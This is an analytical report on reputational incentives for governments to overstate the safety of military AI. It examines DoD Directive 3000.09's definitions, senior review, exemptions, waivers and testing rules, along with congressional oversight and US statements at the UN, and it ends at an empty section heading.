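# Reputational incentives to overstate the safety of national military AI programs

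## What a safety claim about military AI is, and who hears it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, choose and attack targets. Many governments also make public statements about how carefully they use it. The United States has had a policy directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. In November 2023 its State Department issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for Congress.

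A government benefits if people believe its claims that its military AI is safe, because it then looks like a safe partner and a responsible power. If those people also cannot check the claims, the government has a reputational incentive to overstate, that is, to let its programs appear safer than they are. It is hard to establish whether governments act on that incentive, and how often, partly because "safe" can mean several things.

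### The systems in question

Military AI here means autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets to people, not the AI that armies use for maintenance schedules, translation and paperwork.

The definitions of weapons come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy at the centre of the debate. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so the wording is likely to change.

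The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that does not need approval to attack, but its operator can step in and halt an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the 2012 version used "human operator" where the new one uses only "operator", but the department defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

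The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is. An advanced missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked is semi-autonomous, while the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, is arguably autonomous.

The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on which settings and orders people choose, and a photograph can't show that choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who only supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target.

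Software that recommends targets fits these definitions badly. Palantir's Maven system analyses intelligence data and evaluates what to strike, and a person then decides. The directive covers only weapon systems, so advisory software can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A 2026 Just Security article on civilian protection likewise warns that autonomous weapons are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians. A government can therefore be careful about its drones and still omit the software that recommends their targets from its public assurances.

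### Why outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes safety claims about military AI hard to check. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is that the military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous ones, but the department has not directly said that it is not deploying them. Congress sees somewhat more than the public does, because a 2024 law requires an annual report to its defense committees on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

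Unlike a gun, a drone may receive new code after it passes its trials. The Pentagon's directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and it requires new tests after changes to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. A test result therefore describes one version under one set of conditions, and an outsider who obtained it would still need to know which version was used in combat. Even insiders may struggle with target-planning software. One expert in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* considers it almost impossible to understand how such a system reaches a decision.

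Military AI also has few public incident records. Civil aviation investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes that other airlines can learn from, but military AI has no equivalent. A defense bill before the US Senate in 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the reports would go to Congress, and foreign governments and ordinary citizens might never read them.

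### Safety claims and restraint claims

A safety claim is a government's statement that its military AI works as intended, rarely fails and stays under human direction. A restraint claim is a government's statement that it will not build or use a certain capability, even if it works well. People often mistake an official's safety claim for a restraint claim.

When the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the department was committed to developing and using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner". The official announcement, on the Pentagon's DoD ManTech website, offered the directive as proof of this safety claim, calling it "a demonstration of this commitment in action". Before the release, Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the update, told reporters that the directive "does not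 prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Both officials could have been honest, because the department was promising to take care over whatever it built without ruling anything out.

For an example of restraint, we have to look to legislators' proposals. The summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* from Senator Slotkin's office (2026) first calls for safeguards on development, testing and fielding, which is the language of safety. It then lists decisions that must stay with humans "regardless of the merits" of AI, starting with the launch of nuclear weapons. That phrase makes this a commitment to restraint, because no test result would release the military from it.

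The two kinds of claim also require different evidence. A single confirmed sighting of a forbidden weapon disproves a restraint claim. A claim that a weapon rarely fails is about a rate, which takes many uses to measure, so one good or bad strike neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Rule, procedure and outcome

An observer can check safety at three levels: the rule (what the policy says), the procedure (whether people carry out the required steps), and the outcome (what happens in use). An invented case shows how a program can pass at one level and fail at another.

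Suppose a government fields a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers. It has a good rule that a person must approve every target and that engineers must test the drone in realistic conditions, and again after each software change. The engineers test the drone in a desert by daylight, and it does well. Later they install new software so that it can work at dusk. Because an offensive is coming, they test the new version in simulation instead of in the field. In the war, the drone flies over a wet town in the evening and marks a water tanker as a launcher. The operator, who has eight seconds and a poor picture, approves the strike.

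The rule was sound, but the engineers followed only part of the procedure, and a tanker crew died as a result. The next morning, a spokesman can truthfully say that national policy requires a human decision on every strike and that a human made this one.

The eight seconds are fictional, but the worry behind them is current. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The New Yorker found that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Those clicks may satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but they don't show whether the human had time to think.

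Evidence is scarcer for the procedure than for the rule, and scarcest for the outcome. Anyone can download the rule. To judge the procedure, an outsider needs test plans, dates and software versions. Judging the outcome requires a count of attacks and an honest account of what each one hit. Even then, a short record without mistakes is weak evidence of safety, and most new weapons have short records. If the invented drone had made 30 strikes without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

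The word "rarely" is also imprecise. The Pentagon's directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. But the directive does not quantify "acceptable", so two governments could make the same safety claim about weapons with very different error rates.

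### Three forms of overstatement

A safety claim is overstated if it leads its audience to believe more about procedure or outcome than the facts support, even if every sentence in it is true. Three quite different acts can count as overstatement.

The plainest overstatement is a false statement, such as a ministry's announcement that it completed a field trial when it knows it did not. The spokesman in the tanker case instead made a true statement that misleads. Exemptions give officials plenty of opportunities to do this. Directive 3000.09 requires an extra review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, but it exempts, among others, operator-supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles against equipment rather than people. Breaking Defense reported that exemption as new in 2023. An announcement that no weapon had needed the senior review could therefore mean that the military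 had built no autonomous weapons, or that it had built several and all of them were exempt. Many listeners would assume that it had built none.

The remaining form is sincere error, in which the speaker believes the claim and is wrong. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. Small Wars Journal cites an account in which Maven selected the building from outdated information, because nobody had updated the database after the building stopped being part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in 2016 at the latest. An official who had watched the software perform well in trials could have vouched for it in good faith, because trials would not necessarily expose an outdated entry in its data.

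Some real statements are hard to classify. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the directive, which provides for weapons that select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service stresses that "human judgment over the use of force" does not require manual control. The official may have known this or may have been repeating a common misreading. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the statement exaggerated human control in practice, because that depends on which weapons American forces actually use.

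A government that wants a good reputation has a direct reason to make false or misleading statements, but not to be mistaken, although it may have a reason not to look too hard for bad news. Counting the official claims that turned out wrong is therefore not enough to show that reputation was the cause. That would also require knowing what the speakers knew, and those records are usually secret.

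### Who is listening

Allies listen because their troops may have to fight beside these systems. Senator Ruben Gallego's June 2026 letter to the Pentagon about revising the directive mentions risks to "allies, and partners" in its opening sentence (Gallego (2026)). Legislatures listen while they decide what to fund and what to forbid. Suppliers and engineers listen because their products and work go into the weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The public listens mostly when something has gone wrong. Rivals listen for signs of how the weapons would behave in a crisis and how fast the program is moving.

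A public statement reaches every audience at once, which makes it hard to choose a message that suits them all. When a government says it is testing a system patiently, the statement that reassures an ally may sound to a rival like an admission that the program is slow.

### The hypothesis and its main competitor

The hypothesis to test is that governments overstate the safety of their military AI because they gain standing from appearing careful and are unlikely to be caught. The main competing hypothesis is that governments mostly do not bother to overstate it, and prefer to stay silent about safety or boast about speed.

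The Pentagon has said little about its reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss the reviews, though it had just publicized its new process for them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Gallego was still pressing the Pentagon to disclose how it was handling the risks of autonomous weapons. A government trying to improve its reputation might be expected to release a few flattering details. But it could also give strong general assurances while staying silent about particular weapons, and that silence would make the assurances harder to refute.

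Boasts of speed are easy to find too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", and in September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. A one-page Pentagon memo of November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the command's mission in terms of scale, cost and rapid building. The passage Vincent quotes does not mention safety. The memo is weaker evidence than Hegseth's speech because it was an internal planning document, and what officials write to one another about deadlines is a poor guide to the impression they want to make abroad.

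Both accounts can also be true of a single document. In NSPM-11 the White House orders faster adoption of AI and complains that earlier administrations smothered it in bureaucracy. It also promises "rigorous oversight", describes the American military as the most effective and moral in history, and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that behind the rhetoric he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". So a boast about speed does not count against the hypothesis if the same document also makes a safety claim.

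The relevant evidence is the pattern across many statements. If reputation drives overstatement, governments should make their strongest safety claims to audiences that value caution, and the claims should exceed actual practice most where the gap is least likely to be exposed. If the competing explanation is right, governments with weak procedures should say little about safety to any audience, and those that do make statements should talk mainly about the pace of development.

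## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires and what it leaves open

American officials cite Directive 3000.09 as evidence that they are careful with autonomous weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on the duties the directive imposes. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to the rest of the department. It replaced a shorter 2012 order with the same title. Both versions set out how to design and test autonomous weapons, which ones need approval from senior officials, and how to skip that approval in an emergency. A deputy secretary of defense signed each version, so a later deputy secretary can change the rules without a vote in Congress.

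### Which systems it covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through testing to use in combat. They need not use lethal force, so a device that jams enemy radar can count. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA or any other agency.

The Department of Defense also excludes seven kinds of system:

- cyber tools
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
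- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapons

Some of these exemptions are easy to justify, since an unguided bomb does not select targets. Others leave gaps. For example, an unarmed drone whose software finds targets for a distant gun crew falls outside the directive, although its mistakes could be as deadly as an armed drone's.

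The exclusion for systems that are not weapons, the one that can leave out Maven and similar software, does not appear in the 2012 list. Congress has started to address such software separately. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike (a "human in the loop"), though many people think it does one or the other.

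The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive contains a procedure for approving them. The agency also explains that "human judgment" in the directive means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. People can make those decisions before launch. Suppose a commander has a drone that finds and attacks radar transmitters. She checks that the only transmitters in a certain valley are military, limits the drone to that valley for one hour, and launches it. Nobody approves the individual attack, but she has exercised judgment over the use of force, and the drone may well comply with the directive.

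A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and says no single level of human judgment suits every context. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment.

A good argument for this flexibility is that one fixed rule would be too strict for some situations or too loose for others. The crew of a ship under attack from twenty missiles may have only seconds to respond, and could lose the ship if they had to approve every shot. The operator of a drone over a town may have more time and more civilians to consider.

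The directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is so flexible that it is nearly useless to an outsider who wants to check a safety claim. The Department of Defense both claims to meet the requirement and decides what counts as appropriate. Two informed officials could disagree about whether a weapon complies without either misreading the directive.

Other requirements are firmer. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get new input from an operator. An inspector with access to the weapon could test all of these requirements.

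### Testing and retesting

The directive requires realistic tests of every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous weapons and those that need no senior review. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose. They must also carry out developmental tests while the design can still change, and operational tests in realistic conditions of use. The Department of Defense wants confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", such as jamming its radio and putting out decoys. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior.

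These duties apply however the department buys the weapon, but independent scrutiny of the tests covers fewer weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of major programs and of others designated for oversight. For a cheap drone outside that group, the military service that wants it may also be the main judge of whether it passed.

The rules for retesting changed in 2023. Both versions of the directive require new tests after a weapon is modified, but the 2012 text required further testing of each new or revised "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. Under the 2023 text, testing of those states is "appropriate and tailored" and done "as directed by" the test director. The new text also favors automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible", so a retest may involve little or no flight testing unless the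 director orders more.

The change is reasonable for software that engineers update every few weeks. If every update required a full set of field trials, engineers would put off updates, including those that fix dangerous faults. But the change also makes safety depend more on one office's diligence, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

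The directive sets no pass mark, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The department may therefore have numbers that it does not publish.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. In the directive's flow chart, the instruction for systems without approval is "Do not develop or field the system."

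Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, operate only within the intended time and area, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and resist tampering. They also check the plans for testing and for following the department's 2020 AI principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

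Before the officials approve a weapon for fielding, tests must have assessed it in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators must have suitable training, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. Lawyers must also have finished a full legal review.

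These checks are demanding, although the Pentagon has declined to discuss which weapons, if any, have gone through them. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially".

When senior review is required depends on how the directive defines formal development and fielding. In a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. In other programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. A team can therefore do research and build early prototypes of an autonomous weapon without senior approval. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Pentagon could not avoid the review by calling a drone experimental and sending it to war.

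The three officials are supported by a working group drawn from their own offices and from those of the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the test director and the Joint Staff. All its members work for the federal government, with no seat for an outside scientist or an ally. The group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a military service or agency asks. In practice, those who want the weapon make the first judgment about whether it needs the review. If they conclude that it does not, the directive calls for a written record, which an inspector could later check.

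### The four exemptions

The Department of Defense lists four kinds of weapon that do not need the senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously.
- **Supervised defenses for people**, which attack equipment "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They may protect "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would qualify.
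- **Supervised defenses for unmanned systems**, which attack equipment while "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".
- **Weapons that do not kill or strike**, because they apply only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". A radar jammer is the obvious case.

"Supervised" means only that an operator can stop the weapon's attack. The exemption for defending unmanned systems is looser than the one for defending people. It does not contain the words "local defense" and does not require the incoming attack to be sudden or large. The directive therefore leaves open how far a weapon defending an unmanned boat may go from it.

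The limit to "materiel", or equipment, also protects people less than it may seem to. The 2012 version expressly ruled out "selecting humans as targets" under its exemption for supervised defenses. The current wording still excludes targeting a soldier on foot but does not expressly exclude targeting a truck with a driver inside.

### One munition, three ways past the review

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. Suppose the Army has one whose software can recognize armored vehicles and could attack them on its own. The Army or another service could field this munition without the senior review in three ways.

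The simplest way to exempt a weapon from the review is to class it as semi-autonomous. Designers give it no autonomous mode, and officers write instructions under which an operator selects every target. The exemption depends on how people intend the weapon to function, so the software's underlying ability does not trigger the review. Anduril's Altius drone is reportedly an example. Just Security describes an intermediate case, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their radio link, but an operator still flew them until the final dive.

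If the operator chooses each target, the Army has not evaded anything. But "semi-autonomous" also includes some homing weapons that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the weapon will find only the targets an operator selected. The operator need not see the target at the moment of attack, and the weapon could still attack something the operator did not select.

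Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software is deciding which tanks those were, and the operator's choice begins to look like "any tank in this area". A government could call the swarm semi-autonomous under either reading.

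Another way is to use an exemption for defensive weapons. The Navy borrows the munition to protect an unmanned patrol boat. The munition attacks approaching boats without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can call it off. This makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but it is exempt because it is supervised, attacks equipment and defends an unmanned vessel. The exemption sets no distance limit, although attacking a speedboat that is just leaving a harbor 30 kilometers away would be much less clearly defensive than attacking one 200 meters away.

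The last way to avoid the review is a waiver. Suppose the Army wants the munition to hunt for vehicles on its own along a road behind enemy lines. No exemption fits, so the weapon needs the review, but a war has begun and commanders want the weapon next month. In "cases of urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries, who would otherwise conduct the review, may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for the waiver or require a review later.

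Even with a waiver, the Army must still test the weapon and obtain a legal review, because those duties are in parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover. The waiver frees the Army from having to convince three senior officials that the tests were good enough.

The directive also addresses changes that could take a weapon out of its exempt category. If engineers add an autonomous mode to the Army's munition, it needs the review unless another exemption applies. Combatant commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in ways the exemptions do not cover. That duty would presumably extend to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which planners want in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent. But the safeguard works only if somebody recognizes and reports the change, which in a software-driven weapon may be just a new setting.

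### Looser and stricter than in 2012

Most of this structure dates from 2012, and the revision changed it in more than one direction. It widened the exemptions to cover the defense of unmanned vehicles and to let the defense of a base include networked weapons located elsewhere.

Two other deletions matter less than they appear to. The 2012 directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but a weapon designed to choose its own targets in those conditions would not meet the definition of semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 version, a waiver also could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits this rule but requires legal reviews elsewhere in the text.

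In other respects, the 2023 version is stricter. It limits attacks by area as well as time, requires reviewers to consider the risk to non-targets, and adds monitoring after fielding. In 2012, tests were supposed to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, but now they should "provide sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is weaker but more accurate, since no set of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave in war.

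### What Congress and the public can see

The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals, waivers or test results. The Congressional Research Service describes how Congress has used three successive annual defense acts to obtain some of this information for itself.

The fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describing the change and explaining the reasons for it. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, and this requirement is part of the permanent US Code (title 10, section 130g).

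None of these duties gives Congress a veto, and it may be notified of a waiver when the weapon is already in use. Members can then ask questions, hold hearings or cut funds, which gives officials some reason to be careful about what they waive.

The laws and the directive are public, but the notices and reports go to Congress, and other people see them only if someone releases them. A foreign government can therefore know that the Pentagon must report its waivers without knowing whether it has granted any.

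The reporting duties also cover the three versions of the loitering munition unevenly. A waiver for the road-hunting version would require its own notice. The version that defends a patrol boat might appear in the yearly report, because it is a lethal autonomous weapon. The semi-autonomous version would probably not appear in either. Classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous is thus the easiest way to avoid the senior review and also the one Congress is least likely to hear about. The accuracy of the Pentagon's classification matters most in these cases, which the fewest outsiders can check.

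### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive may change soon. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed on September 3.

The memorandum specifies little about what the new text should contain. It does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or "appropriate levels of human judgment". The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy could justify a shorter review or more exemptions, because it includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it could also justify stricter tests, because it includes making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

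The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. An autonomous weapon could meet that definition without a person approving each target. The order is therefore compatible with the existing approach to human judgment and does not add a human-in-the-loop requirement.

No public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a version without publicizing it. If so, the fiscal 2024 law would still require it to tell the defense committees within 30 days. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so even a published update might not contain all the new instructions.

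Another of its orders gave the secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to send White House and cyber officials standard methods for testing national security AI, for review before publication "where appropriate". If published, the methods would let outsiders judge whether the tests were hard, but would not reveal how any particular weapon performed.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, completed on June 10, would codify the senior review and specify criteria for testing, Arms Control Today reports. A deputy secretary could then no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive.

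The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if its automation failed. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a bad strike, investigators could use those records to find out what the software did, instead of relying on the operator's memory. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would help fill the gap in incident records, at least for people with access to it.

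The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so the committee is not trying to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons. The draft's only categorical ban is on using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

A law can also leave the Pentagon as much discretion as a directive does. A separate Senate bill, available on GovInfo, imposes similar duties only "to the maximum extent practicable" and requires human supervision during a mission only "when appropriate given system design". If the bill passed, the Pentagon would still decide much of what "appropriate" means, although only Congress could change the law.

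The Senate had not passed the defense bill as of the last clear public record. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The last Senate action in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a record from late summer, is a July 27 entry about the motion to take up the bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), from mid-October, still compares the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

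A month later, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a separate spending bill, still referred to the defense act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the act was not yet law. No report of its passage had appeared by early December. Until the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, the senior review remains a Pentagon policy, and no statute requires the incident repository.

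## How a policy document becomes proof of good conduct

Most people with an opinion about American military AI have never read Directive 3000.09. They have drawn their conclusions from hearing an official mention it or reading that the United States has strict rules.

A government adopts a rule on military AI, and an official cites it abroad as evidence of care. Listeners tend to infer that the armed forces follow the rule, and then that their weapons rarely go wrong, although the official spoke only about the rule.

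Both inferences have some merit. An army with a written testing requirement is probably more likely to test its weapons than an army without one, and tested weapons probably fail less often. But details get lost between the policy and the conclusion, and many of them would have made the listener less confident.

### What the January 2023 announcement left out

In its press release for the 2023 revision, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the Pentagon cited its commitment to being "a transparent global leader in establishing responsible policies" on military autonomy and AI. Read literally, this is a claim only about writing policies, and it has a good basis. The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to CSIS's 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion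 Remains Widespread*.

Kathleen Hicks, who signed the new directive, made a larger claim in the same release, saying the update would help the United States "remain the global leader" in safety as well as in building and fielding new systems. The word "remain" implies that the country already led in safety. To support that claim about outcomes, the department would have needed failure rates for its own weapons and for another country's. The release included neither. It summarized the directive, so it supported Hicks's claim only with respect to the department's rules.

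The summary lists four requirements but omits the senior review, its exemptions and the waiver. Although leaving out the exemptions makes the policy look better, the summary also leaves out the directive's most impressive safeguard, the approval of three top officials. The omissions therefore look more like ordinary shortening than an attempt to mislead.

Three of the four requirements also depend on the word "appropriate", which the release does not explain. In one of them, the directive requires that a weapon be shown to work in realistic conditions, but the release's wording is "The weapon system has demonstrated appropriate performance". A hurried reader who sees that out of context could mistake it for a test result.

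The press release omitted the exemptions from senior review, so a diplomat who relied on it would have missed them. Specialist reporters supplied some of the missing detail the same day. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* lists the exemptions, although a note at the end indicates that the journalists added them after first publishing the story.

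### American statements at the United Nations

In a 2024 paper for the UN secretary-general on lethal autonomous weapons, the United States openly used its policies as evidence of its character. It listed the directive, the Pentagon's AI principles and several related strategies, and said it had published them "to demonstrate" its commitment to using new technology responsibly. Publication supports that claim only in part. Other governments can read the rules and object to them, but they can't tell from a published policy whether anyone follows it.

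The 2024 paper is more informative than the press release about the word "appropriate". It defends the term's flexibility but also gives an example of bad practice, in which an operator approves a weapon's recommendations by reflexively pressing a button and so exercises little or no judgment. An investigator could apply that test to a real crew. An explanation of the rule can't show whether American crews would pass, because that depends on the procedures they follow.

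As evidence of outcomes, the United States pointed out that militaries have used Phalanx and Aegis, two systems that defend ships against missiles, for decades "without controversy". This is weak evidence that newer weapons are safe, because a lack of controversy doesn't measure how often the systems failed, and shooting down missiles at sea is a very different task from finding enemy vehicles in a town.

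Later statements made stronger claims with less explanation. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the American delegation told a UN committee in October that the United States continued to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". A claim about use covers both procedure and outcomes. The delegation mentioned President Trump's AI Action Plan but gave no test results or record of use, so it supported neither part of the claim.

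Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee approved a resolution on military AI on November 6 over American and Russian opposition. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation again called the country the "gold standard" for how AI is used, this time on the grounds that the American military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI.

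Both reasons offer rules as evidence for a claim about use. Being first shows that the United States took the initiative in 2012 and 2020, but not that American forces still follow those documents, or follow them more closely than other armies follow the ones they wrote later.

### What listeners add

Listeners usually have to guess about procedure, and even specialists can guess too generously. In *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that the American standard in practice requires commanders and operators to be able to intervene in a system and override it. The directive requires clear procedures for turning functions on and off, but its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator cannot override, and senior officials may approve them. The Senate Armed Services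 Committee would have had little reason to add the ability to intervene to its draft defense act if it were already compulsory for every weapon.

American officers have made similar mistakes. CSIS quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that department policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, then the head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal attacks on people. CSIS points out that both were wrong about the policy. An ally who heard the claim from a four-star general would have had good reason to believe it, and the general would have believed it too.

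A listener can only guess without knowing whether each weapon passed the senior review, qualified for an exemption or received a waiver. The department has a system for assembling some of this information, but nobody has to publish the result. Michael Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the directive's working group would gather what senior leaders need for a review and "put the paper package together".

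It is just as uncertain whether following the procedure will produce a safe weapon, because a weapon can pass every required test and still fail in combat. Outsiders rarely see the test results that would help them estimate that risk.

### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which it adopted in 2020, are five qualities that its AI should have:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
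- **Equitable:** the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and engineers test it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and can disengage or deactivate the system.

The principles apply to the department's own work. Officials in the senior review check a weapon's plans against them, so the principles have some force inside the Pentagon. But they do not require the department to report or prove its compliance to outsiders.

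The scope of the principles was also unclear for some time. In a May 2021 memo on implementing them, Hicks applied them to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". CSIS noted a year later that the department had still not defined the term. A foreign official who heard that American weapons follow the principles could not have known which weapons the statement covered.

### The Political Declaration

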